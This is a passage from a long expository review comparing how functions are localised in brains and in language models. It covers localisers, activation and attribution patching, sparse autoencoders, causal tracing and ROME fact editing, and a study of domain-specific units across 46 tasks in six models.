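The argument shows that an undiscoverable mapping is possible, but not that brains contain one. Brains clearly do not scramble everything, since researchers can read a fly's heading from a ring of neurons and a line's tilt from cells in the visual cortex. Other neurons must also be able to use the signals, which favours codes that are fairly easy to read. Ozkirli and colleagues accept that only some functions pose this problem. They add that finding a mapping shows it is discoverable, but researchers can never know that a mapping is impossible to find.

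### Sensory and association cortex

The best-established maps are mostly in the parts of the cortex that handle the senses and movement. Association cortex, which makes up most of the rest, combines different kinds of information and contributes to abilities such as reasoning and memory.

In *Mapping the structure-function relationship along macroscale gradients in the human brain*, Collins, Chishti and colleagues (2024) tested whether structure and function match equally well across the brain. They estimated the fibre connections between 696 patches of brain in 1,065 people. They used thousands of published fMRI studies to find how active each patch tended to be for 334 functions. If structure and function correspond closely, patches with similar connections should be active for similar functions.

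Across the whole brain, the fibre measures explained at most 34 per cent of the variation in how similar the patches' activity was. The match was closer in primary sensory and motor cortex than in association cortex. It was also closer for functions such as "vision" and "foot" than for "retention" and "sensitivity". Some of this difference may come from the labels, since "sensitivity" could refer to many things.

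Hiersche and colleagues found a close match throughout the brain, but they used correlated activity, while Collins and colleagues used estimates of physical fibres. Regions of association cortex may work together through indirect routes that these estimates miss.

The results fit the view that sensory and motor functions are easier to assign to particular regions, but they do not test it directly, because a region could have predictable connections and still serve many functions. Anderson's data suggest that regions towards the back of the brain, which include the visual areas, are active in more domains than those at the front. Both findings could be true if visual cortex performs a few stable operations that many tasks use.

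### Experiments that could decide

More activation maps alone are unlikely to settle the dispute, because each side can explain widespread activity. These results would be more informative:

| Question | Would favour localisation | Would favour the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Does a region serve many functions? | Detailed scans of individuals separate the tasks into neighbouring patches, or one operation specified beforehand predicts which new tasks need the region | Disrupting the same small patch impairs tasks from several domains, and no single operation predicts which ones |
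| Is the function degenerate? | Disrupting one region impairs the function, and no other region can restore it | Disrupting either of two regions has no effect, but disrupting both impairs the function |
| Does the function belong to a coalition? | A region makes the same contribution whichever partners are active | Blocking one of its connections impairs one task, and blocking another impairs a different task |

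Researchers can silence particular regions and connections in animals, though the sudden loss of input may also disturb healthy regions. Reading and arithmetic are harder to study this way because the experiments must use people, and magnetic pulses and ultrasound affect far more tissue than a single small patch or connection.

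## How functions are located in artificial neural networks

Researchers can switch off any part of an artificial neural network, as often as they like, and see which tasks it then performs worse. In people, they can briefly disrupt part of the brain with magnetic pulses or, during surgery, with an electric current, but they cannot choose sites freely or limit the effect to particular neurons. Much of the work on artificial networks now concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which write by predicting one piece of text at a time.

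### The parts of a language model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which serves as a running state. The state passes through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the state as its input and adds its own output to it:

new state = old state + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

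Attention heads bring information into each token's state from the states of other tokens (only earlier ones in most models). The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's state separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's state into a score for every token that could come next.

Because every part adds to the same state, a head in layer 20 can respond to something an MLP added in layer 3. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) studies a fairly small model with 32 layers, 32 attention heads per layer, and 4,096 numbers in each token's state.

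| Part | What it is | Closest counterpart in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | A number, set during training, that fixes how strongly one unit affects another | Synapse |
| Unit | One number that the model computes afresh for each token | Neuron |
| Attention head or MLP | A group of units that carries out one step | Local circuit |
| Layer | The heads and MLP that work at the same stage | Region |
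| Circuit | The connected parts that carry out a task, often across many layers | Circuit or brain network |

Levels of organisation in artificial neural networks correspond only loosely to those in brains. Swapping two units inside an MLP, along with their weights, would not change the text the model produces. Units in a standard layer therefore have no real neighbours, and no borders separate groups of them, so only the order of the layers matters.

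Artificial neural networks also have no physical wiring to build or maintain, so they lack the pressure that keeps connections short in the cortex. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, add that the brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, which may favour keeping most neurons quiet. Nothing in a model's training penalises active units.

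Researchers can also read and change every unit in an artificial network on every input. They avoid the problems of brain imaging, where each voxel combines signals from many neurons, and of stroke studies, where the damage follows the arteries, but they still have to work out what their measurements mean.

### Localisers and probes

The localiser for the human language network can be used on a model with little change. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words. They recorded the running state after every layer, which in Llama-3-8B gives 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units. They then used a t-test to compare each unit's activations on the two kinds of text, and called the units with the highest scores "language units".

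They then set the top 1 per cent of units to zero. Given the words "The quick brown fox", one model continued with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". When they instead zeroed the same number of randomly chosen units, the model continued with "jumps over the lazy dog".

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, object that the localiser may have found something other than a language network. A few units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in their layer, and disturbing them severely impairs a model on any task. Size alone should not give a unit a high t-score, because multiplying all its activations by 20 leaves the score unchanged. But some of these units may also respond differently to sentences and made-up words. The localiser could then select them, and the damage from zeroing them could be mistaken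 for the loss of a language network.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, added controls that partly address the concern that the method simply picks unusual units. For each of 67 points of grammar, they compared activations on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in seven models. They identified units separately from two halves of the sentences, and the two sets overlapped by 63 to 95 per cent on average, depending on the point of grammar. When they instead gave grammatical sentences random labels, the overlap fell to about 1 per cent, as expected by chance. If the method simply picked unusual units, the overlap should have stayed high.

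Zeroing the top 1 per cent of units found with one half lowered accuracy on the other half by 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for random units. The average drop ranged from 0.76 points in one model to 20.91 in another. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that removing the top 5 per cent lowered accuracy by 15.17 points, compared with 12.72 for the same share of random units. The choice of units therefore made little difference when that many were removed.

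The localiser has worked less well for social and mathematical reasoning. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) looked for social units by comparing 10 stories about false beliefs with 10 about photographs that no longer matched the world, and for mathematical units by comparing hard and easy sums. Removing the top units did no more harm than removing random ones, and the "mathematical" units mattered more for the social tasks than the "social" units did.

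Ten stories are very few, and the two sets may differ in many ways besides false belief. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) used 100 new items per condition, covered several kinds of social reasoning and applied a stricter statistical test. It reports causal evidence for social units, so the earlier failure may have come from the localiser rather than the models.

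A probe is a decoder for a network's activations. Wang and Veitch trained one on each of their model's 1,024 attention heads to tell truthful answers from untruthful ones:

P(truthful) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b))

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the head's activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. They selected the 16 heads whose probes were most accurate. As with decoding from a brain, an accurate probe shows that the information is available in the head, but not that the model uses it.

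### What to put in place of a missing part

Ablation tests whether the model needs a part, and the result depends on what replaces that part's activation. Zero is the simplest choice, but Hanna and colleagues point out that few units are normally at zero, so later layers receive input unlike any they received in training. Suddenly silencing part of a brain can give misleading results for a similar reason. Using a unit's average activation is less disruptive, but the average can also be unusual in context. The safest replacement is usually the unit's activation on a different input, which is called activation patching.

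Suppose the original input is "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", and the altered input is "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". If swapping in a unit's activation from the altered input makes "is" more likely than "are", the unit matters for agreement. A unit that merely helps the model produce English should have a similar activation on both inputs, so swapping it changes little.

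Even a clean ablation shows only that a part is necessary. To test whether a set of parts is also sufficient, Hanna and colleagues keep one candidate circuit intact and swap everything outside it. They score the circuit by its faithfulness:

F = (m_circuit − m_altered) ÷ (m_full − m_altered)

Here m measures how much higher the model scores the right verb than the wrong one. With invented values of 0.8 for the full model, −0.7 for the fully altered one and 0.6 for the circuit, F is 1.3 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.87. F can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out parts of the model that lower m.

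Across five models, the smallest circuits found with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 contained on average 0.71 per cent of a model's connections for subject–verb agreement and 3 per cent for remembering the colours of objects. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that faithfulness scores depend on the kind of ablation.

### Attribution patching, with a worked example

Activation patching requires a separate run of the model to test each part on each input. The models Han and colleagues studied have between 1.3 and 2.5 million units inside their MLPs, so testing each one this way would be too slow. They instead used attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once. According to *AtP* (2024), it needs two forward passes and a backward pass, which is the calculation also used to guide training.

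For each unit, the estimate is

effect = (activation on original input − activation on altered input) × gradient

The gradient is how fast the output measure changes as the unit's activation changes. One of the team's pairs is "86 + 15" (answer 101) and "86 + 16" (answer 102). For this pair, the output measure is the model's score for 101 minus its score for 102, and we take the gradient on the original input. The numbers below are invented.

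| Unit | Activation on 86 + 15 | Activation on 86 + 16 | Difference | Gradient | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| C | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| D | 0.4 | 1.4 | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Unit A supports the answer 101. Replacing its activation with the one from the altered input should lower the measure by about 1.2. Unit B distinguishes the two sums better than any other unit, so a probe would single it out, but the answer does not depend on it. Unit D works against the right answer. Han and colleagues added up each unit's scores over many pairs and kept the top 0.1 per cent, considering only units with positive scores, so they would select units like A.

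The method misses unit C because its activation is the same for both sums, even though the answer depends on it. Unit C might represent the number 86, or the fact that this is an addition. A different altered input, such as "87 + 15" or "86 − 15", could reveal it. The choice of altered input partly determines what researchers find, as the choice of control condition does in a brain scan.

The estimate also assumes that the output changes linearly with activation. Suppose instead that A contributes 0.2a² to the measure, where a is its activation. The gradient at a = 2 is still 0.8, but the contribution falls from 0.8 to 0.05, so the true effect is 0.75 rather than the estimated 1.2.

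Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to non-linear steps later in the network, not to the unit itself. They correct it with the curvature of the measure:

drop ≈ gradient × difference − ½ × curvature × difference²

For unit A this gives 1.2 − ½ × 0.4 × 1.5² = 0.75, which is correct. Real networks do not follow exact parabolas, but a version of the correction applied in several small steps cut the error by up to 82 per cent in a model with 8 billion weights.

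Uncorrected estimates can be inaccurate. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), estimates for a model's connections were about twice as large as the exact effects and accounted for only 27 per cent of their variation. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and exact effects in one model that controls robots.

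*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components accounted for 80 per cent of the error in attribution patching on GPT-2, an early language model. In such cases, researchers can screen every component with this fast approximation and measure the doubtful ones exactly. Han and colleagues also ablated the units they had selected before drawing conclusions about them.

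### When single units are the wrong parts

All these rankings are hard to interpret if one unit responds to unrelated things. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described a unit in an image-recognition network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own pattern across many units.

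Two units are enough to represent three features:

| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French text | 1 | 0 |
| A date | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| A cooking term | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read out a feature, a later layer multiplies each unit's activation by that unit's number in the feature's row and adds the results. If only a date is present, the total is about 1 for the date and −0.5 for each of the other two features. A layer that treats negative totals as zero therefore detects only the date. If French text and a date occur together, the total for each is 0.5, which is weaker but still correct. If all three features occur, the activations cancel out. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once.

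A localiser that compared French with other text would label unit 1 a "French unit". Ablating it would remove the French signal but also weaken the other two signals. This sharing differs from the mixed selectivity of prefrontal neurons, where a response to a combination can itself be useful. In an artificial network, cats and cars may share a unit just because they seldom appear together.

Researchers try to recover the underlying features with a sparse dictionary. They train a second, simpler network, often a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's activations from a long list of patterns:

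activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a pattern across units, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input. There are usually many more patterns than units. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activations and the total strength of the features, so only a few should be active at a time. In the example above, a good dictionary would recover the three rows of the table.

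A transcoder is a similar network that uses sparse features to predict an MLP's output from its input. Researchers can replace the MLPs with transcoders, trace how features in one layer contribute to features in later ones, and draw the result as an attribution graph. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, includes such a graph for the sum 36 + 59. One group of features tracked the approximate size of the answer, while another computed its last digit. A localiser for "addition" could have found both groups without showing that they had different functions.

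Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs treat the tokens each attention head draws on as given, so they don't explain why the head draws on those tokens. The rebuilt activations also never match the originals exactly, and the missing part may matter.

The features depend partly on how researchers train the dictionary. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained large sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting point, and only about 30 per cent of the features matched. A list of features, like a map of the cortex produced by a clustering algorithm, therefore does not show that the system has exactly those parts.

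A dictionary also fits one version of a model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) changes a fact in a model to locate that fact in an attribution graph. The transcoder was trained on the original model and became much less accurate as more facts were changed, so each edited model contains only one changed fact.

### Locating a fact and editing it

If a model stores a fact in one place, that should be the place to change it. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing to find it. For the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, it works like this:

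1. Give the model "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record all its activations. In one case, it gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability drops to 0.001.
3. Keep the noise, but restore the original activations of one token in a few neighbouring layers, and measure how much of the probability returns.
4. Repeat this for every token and group of layers.

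On average, restoring early-to-middle MLPs at the last token of the subject's name had a large effect. Meng's team therefore edited the weights W of one such MLP. If k is the pattern of activations that stands for the subject and v* is an output that leads to the new answer, their method, called ROME, looks for a small change Δ such that

(W + Δ)k ≈ v*

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing results barely helped to predict how well an edit would work once the layer was known, although ROME's success had seemed to confirm the location. The study traced 652 facts in a model called GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in the edits' success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

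ROME had an average success score above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Tracing also explained little when success varied more. Across several editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing explained at most a further 3.2 percentage points.

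Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers add to the running state. So changing a model's answer by editing a layer doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

Wang and Veitch found the same problem with their 16 "truthful" heads. Shifting these heads' activations towards the average for truthful answers made the model more truthful, while doing the same to random heads often had no noticeable effect. But the shift and the probe relied on the same activations. When they instead trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, editing 16 random heads often worked as well as editing the chosen ones. They also tested 24 randomly picked heads one at a time. For five of them, editing that head alone was as effective as retraining the whole model for truthfulness, yet the probe was not accurate on any of the five.

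Later work has also found that tracing can be unstable. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location in layers 12, 16 and 20 for three wordings of the same question. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced general rules to earlier layers when the prompt gave a formula or description, and to middle layers when it gave a worked case. But researchers still use the method. *Moir* (2026) uses it to choose which layers to edit, and reports that the tracing peak in one model moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after the model was trained to follow instructions.

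Researchers may not need to locate each fact separately. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited facts at every layer and compared the results from each fact's best layer with those from the single layer that worked best overall. The single layer was nearly as good in most of their tests. In one of the harder tests, the success score was 0.89 with each fact's best layer, 0.83 with the best single layer and 0.69 with the layer identified by tracing.

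Tracing works better as a rough guide. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) tested models that fill in missing words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Tracing again pointed to early-to-middle MLPs at the last token of the subject, although the peak was weaker and more spread out. Edits also worked best at that token, and in a range of layers that overlapped the traced range but did not match it exactly.

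Finer localisation can help with other goals, such as leaving unrelated facts unchanged. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual units instead of whole layers. Its edits disturbed neighbouring facts less, and the method still worked after hundreds of edits, while ROME performed poorly with 100. *SCAN* (2026) uses attribution graphs to choose what to change, and did better than other methods on almost every measure after 1,000 successive edits. These results show that targeting small parts reduces side effects, but a smaller edit might do less damage wherever it is made.

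The clearest match between location and function comes from a model built with a separate, addressable memory. In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026), each measured fact was controlled by one memory site, and interfering with other sites left the fact intact. The model used the same site when it needed the fact for the second step of a two-step question, so an edit there could change its answers to both the direct question and the two-step question.

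## How specialised trained networks turn out to be

The sites in that memory model are separate because its designers made them so, but most networks start without such divisions. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) tested whether training can produce them by training image-recognition networks on faces, objects or both. *A tale of two lexica* reports that a network trained on faces was worse at categorising objects than one trained on objects, and vice versa, so the features that suit one task do not fully serve the other. Networks trained on both tasks did both well and separated them into distinct pathways. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the early stages processed all images and only the final stages specialised in faces, as in the brain.

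Nothing in the networks' design favoured faces, so the result shows that a face system can develop without an innate plan for one. Nancy Kanwisher, who worked on the study, told MIT News that the brain has a separate face system because "that is what an optimized solution looks like". According to a World Wide summary of a talk about the work, however, there was less separation for food and cars, which do not appear to have specialised systems in the human brain.

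The separation matters more than the presence of face-selective units, because those units can appear without training. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* describes earlier studies that found face-selective and number-selective units in networks with random weights. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* suggests that such networks could help explain how face selectivity might be innate. Finding face units in a trained network with a localiser therefore doesn't show that training produced them, or that the network uses them to recognise people.

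### Forty-six tasks in six language models

Han and colleagues looked for a similar division of labour in six language models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They used 46 tasks from four domains: language (such as making a verb agree with its subject), formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and short computer programs), physical reasoning (whether an object floats or sinks) and social reasoning (how someone feels after losing a competition). In people, language draws on the language network and formal reasoning draws on the multiple-demand network. Researchers have also described a network for physical reasoning and one for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel.

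The team kept a task for a given model only if the model answered both versions of a problem correctly at least 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 25 per cent. They then used attribution patching to pick out the 0.1 per cent of units that contributed most to each task, which is 1,311 to 2,523 units depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks with the Jaccard index:

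overlap = units selected for both tasks ÷ units selected for either task

To test whether the units mattered, they ablated the units selected for one task and measured accuracy on a different task. The table gives the accuracy losses in percentage points, averaged across the models.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
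|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs of tasks | 46 | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

In all six models, the overlap within domains was 3.5 to 5.9 times the overlap across domains. The units for different domains were mostly in the same middle and late layers, although some language units were also in early layers. The models therefore have specialised sets of units but nothing like separate regions.

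The bottom row slightly overstates the result because it gives every pair of tasks equal weight, and formal reasoning accounts for 380 of the 580 pairs within a domain. If each domain counted equally, the average overlap within domains would be about 11 per cent and the average loss of accuracy about 19 points. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between losses of 7.9 and 2.0 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

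The size of the losses also depends on the kind of ablation. Han and colleagues mainly used activation patching, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In one model they also replaced each unit's activation with its average, which reduced the loss within formal reasoning from 32.9 points to 8.0 and the loss within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. Losses were still larger within domains than across them, so the specialisation does not depend on the method. But a model can evidently do most of these tasks without the units that contribute most to them, perhaps because other units do similar work.

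A larger ablation gave an example of a double dissociation. The team set the top 5 per cent of one model's units for either language or physical reasoning to zero, then asked how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. The model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right without its language units, whereas it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions without its physical reasoning units. This is only one question put to one model, so the accuracy scores are better evidence.

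### How much overlap would chance produce?

Han and colleagues describe the units for different domains as largely distinct, and an overlap of 3.0 per cent does look close to none. To judge it, we need to know what two unrelated sets would share. Suppose a model has N units and each task selects a fraction f of them at random. The two sets share f²N units on average, and together they contain 2fN − f²N. The expected overlap is therefore about

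f²N ÷ (2fN − f²N) = f ÷ (2 − f)

With f = 0.001, two random sets would overlap by 0.05 per cent. Tasks from different domains overlap by 3.0 per cent, about 60 times as much. In a model with two million units, each task's set contains 2,000 units. Two random sets would share about 2 of these, while sets that overlap by 3.0 per cent share about 117, and sets that overlap by 12.9 per cent share about 457.

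Random selection is a weak null model here, as it was for the wiring of the fly's brain, because some units have little influence on any answer and so have no chance of being selected. If all the tasks drew their top units at random from the same 1.7 per cent of the model, chance would produce an overlap of 3.0 per cent. But a small pool of units that matters for grammar, sums and emotions would be a shared system, so the domains are not completely separate even if the overlap arose this way.

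The domains also look less distinct if we select more units. The first three columns of this table come from Han and colleagues, and the last uses the formula above.

| Units selected for each task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Expected from random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.025% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

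The most important units are the most specialised, while lower-ranked units serve many domains. Even among the top 0.1 per cent, two tasks from the same domain share less than a quarter of their units. Formal reasoning tasks therefore use overlapping sets of units rather than a single module common to all of them.

### Shared topics or shared functions?

Tasks in the same domain also resemble each other on the surface. Physical problems mention objects and materials, and social problems mention people. The models may therefore use different units for different topics, regardless of the reasoning required.

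Han and colleagues tested this by sorting the tasks into four groups based only on how similar their wording was. They compared these groups with the four domains using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random groups. Groups based on shared units scored 0.78. Groups based on wording scored 0.39 with the best measure of meaning, which compares whole sentences, and 0.12 with a simple comparison of vocabulary.

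They also fitted a regression of the form

overlap = a + b × (same domain) + c × (similarity of wording)

where "same domain" is 1 or 0. If topic explained everything, b would be zero. It was 0.38 to 0.47 with three measures of similarity but only 0.14 with the sentence measure. In other words, two tasks from the same domain overlapped by 0.14 standard deviations more than two equally similar tasks from different domains. The domain still matters, but similar meaning could account for a good part of the pattern.

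These controls compare the questions but not the answers. Most of the formal tasks end in a number, and the team measured each unit's contribution just before the answer, so units that help produce any number could make sums and computer programs look related. Seven of the nine physical tasks also share one template, with two solved examples before the question. Giving tasks from different domains the same format and possible answers would be a stronger test.

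The team also ran the analysis on GPT-2, which is far smaller and cannot do most of the tasks. In GPT-2, language was separate from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from one another. Han and colleagues conclude that the modules depend on being able to solve the tasks and not only on representing what the words mean, which GPT-2 can do. This is suggestive, but GPT-2 usually ranked the same answer higher in both versions of a reasoning problem. Attribution patching looks for units that make the answer change, so there was little for it to detect. Models that can solve about half of the problems would give a fairer comparison.

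The resemblance to the brain is partly an assumption. The team assigned tasks to brain networks based on general knowledge of each network, and they acknowledge that many of the tasks have never been tested in a scanner. Judging whether an action is moral, for example, counts as a theory-of-mind task. The study also did not test whether the counterpart of the multiple-demand network contributes more to hard physical and social problems than to easy ones, as a real counterpart should. Scanning people while they do the same 46 tasks would show whether the two sets of groupings match.

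### Why other studies found less separation

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) distinguishes formal competence (getting the form of language right) from functional competence (using language to reason or achieve something in the world). Of these, only formal competence belongs to the language network in people. Hanna and colleagues looked for this division in five models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Their formal tasks included agreement and forming plurals, and their functional tasks included tracking objects and recalling capital cities.

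They found little sign of a single language circuit. The median overlap was 0.15 between the circuits for two formal tasks and 0.11 between those for a formal task and a functional one. Every circuit included all of the model's MLPs, and most of the connections shared by all the circuits ran between MLPs. Written instructions might have forced the functional circuits to include language processing, so the team also tested sums written in symbols and a task of repeating random tokens. The circuits for these tasks overlapped with the formal ones by 0.09 on average, so the overlap between formal and functional circuits probably does not come from the wording.

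The separation was clearer when they ran one task's circuit on another task. Formal circuits had a median faithfulness of 0.11 on other formal tasks. When a circuit of one kind was run on a task of the other kind, the median was 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction. Faithfulness gives more weight to the connections that matter most, whereas overlap counts all connections equally. The clearer separation therefore fits Han and colleagues' finding that the most important units are the most specialised. Still, a median of 0.11 means that a circuit for one grammatical task typically recovered only about a tenth of a model's performance on another.

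The variety of tasks also matters. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* reports shared units for tasks that all involve agreement, while Hanna and colleagues' formal tasks ranged from agreement to knowing that a rose is a flower. Language tasks have less in common when "language" is defined broadly.

Localisers have worked better for language than for reasoning. *The LLM Language Network* found units whose removal disrupted language, but the results for reasoning were mixed, according to Han and colleagues. Jamaa and colleagues then tested 16 models, five of which also processed images. Removing the least active units sometimes did more harm than removing those picked by their social and mathematical localisers. Unlike attribution patching, localisers can select units that do not affect the answer, which probably explains some of the difference in results.

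Tsvilodub and colleagues studied how social reasoning, or theory of mind, relates to pragmatics, the understanding of what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, as with irony. Across 48 models, those that did well on one tended to do well on the other (r = 0.68), and theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than general language scores did. In 20 models, the team then set to zero the theory-of-mind units, which had responded differently to social stories and control stories. This impaired both abilities more than zeroing the same number of units that had not responded differently to the two kinds of story.

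This supports the idea that the two abilities share units, but not that the units are purely social. The team could not show that removing them harmed pragmatics more than general language. Removing them also made models worse at tracking which object was in which box. Following who believes what may require the same kind of tracking, in which case "theory of mind" would be too narrow a name for what these units do. The localiser based on stories about what speakers intend should have been the closest to pragmatics, but it did not have the predicted effect.

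### Why training might separate functions

Because training does not penalise active units, Han and colleagues conclude that specialisation can arise without pressure to save energy. They suggest that it arises because it reduces interference between computations. For example, to predict the end of a detective novel, a model may have to work out motives, the path of a bullet and the structure of a sentence at the same time. If the same units handled all three, the signals could get mixed up.

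Interference can also occur during learning. Suppose a training step reduces a model's error on task A. Let g_A and g_B be lists of how fast the errors on tasks A and B change as each weight increases, and let η be the size of the step. The error on B then changes by about

−η × (g_A · g_B)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. If the tasks need opposite changes to the same weights, this sum is negative and the error on B rises. If they depend on different weights, the sum is zero and learning A leaves B alone. If they benefit from the same changes, the sum is positive, and sharing units helps both. Tasks that require similar operations should therefore share units while conflicting tasks separate, which is roughly what the overlaps show.

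The same account could explain why faces separated from objects more than cars did, if telling faces apart needs unusual features. But neither explanation has been tested directly in language models. Han and colleagues studied models that were already trained and did not measure how much the tasks interfered during training. One could train models with different amounts of conflict between tasks and see whether more conflict produces more separation.

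Han and colleagues compare brains and models to bats and whales, which evolved echolocation separately. When unrelated systems reach the same solution, the problem itself probably favours it. But language models are more closely related to brains than bats are to whales in this respect, because they learned from text that people wrote. People write about sums, feelings and falling objects in different ways and often in different places, so a model might divide its units along the same lines. All six models also learned from broadly similar kinds of text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

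### Giving the units a place

Since the units of a standard model have no physical positions, their specialisation cannot produce anything like the fusiform face area. Topographic models add positions. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, took an existing model that handles images, sound and text, and arranged the units from all its layers on one flat sheet. They then trained it on about 4,500 videos to minimise

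total loss = task loss + α × spatial loss

The task loss keeps the model's answers close to those of the original. Within small neighbourhoods on the sheet, the spatial loss compares the distance between each pair of units with how similarly they respond. It is low when neighbours respond alike and more distant units respond less alike. The number α sets the weight of the spatial loss.

Clusters of units that preferred faces, scenes, speech or sentences appeared on the sheet, although nobody had labelled these categories during training. The team measured their selectivity as d′, the difference between the average responses to two conditions divided by their standard deviation. If responses follow a bell curve, we can turn d′ into the chance that a randomly chosen target item produces a stronger response than a randomly chosen control:

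| Cluster | Comparison | d′ | Chance that the target wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Sentences and made-up words | 1.39 | 84% |
| Multiple-demand | Sums and story questions | 0.54 | 65% |
| Faces | Faces and objects | 0.36 | 60% |
| Theory of mind | False beliefs and outdated photographs | 0.15 | 54% |

All of these preferences were statistically significant, but the theory-of-mind cluster responded almost equally to its two conditions. Han and colleagues add that the study did not test whether the three reasoning and language clusters overlap, or whether the model depends on them.

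AlKhamissi and colleagues did test the face cluster causally, by suppressing the top 10 per cent of face-selective units in the part of the model that processes images. The model almost completely lost its ability to identify faces but still recognised bodies, scenes and objects. When they activated 15 per cent of the face units, it classified nearly every picture as containing a face. These results resemble the effects of disrupting face areas in people and monkeys, and they show that the model uses the cluster.

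The spatial loss stands in for the pressure in real brains to keep wiring short. It explains why similar units gather in one place, but probably not why they specialise. A version of the model trained without the spatial loss matched the responses of human visual areas about as well, and both versions performed about equally on a test that combined images, sound and text. The clusters' positions are weak evidence about human anatomy, because the team chose where on the sheet to put the parts for sight, sound and language.

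The model also suggested two preferences that the researchers had not seen described before, for animals and for natural landscapes. They found matching activity in the prefrontal cortex of people watching films. So far this evidence comes from a single set of scans, and films of snakes and mountains may attract more or less attention than other films.

### Expert models and matching brain areas

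If language models and brains divide functions among their parts in similar ways, specialising a model in one domain might make its activity more like that of the matching brain area. Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with three models in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*. They made six "experts" from each model, one each for sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract content, either by adding an instruction to the input or by further training.

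They used scans of 62 people listening to stories or reading. For each expert, a regression learned to predict activity at each point in the brain from the expert's activations while it processed the same text. The team then ranked the six experts in each of six brain areas, which they had outlined using published fMRI studies. By chance, the matching expert would have an average rank of 3.5, so they calculated

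displacement = 3.5 − average rank of the matching experts

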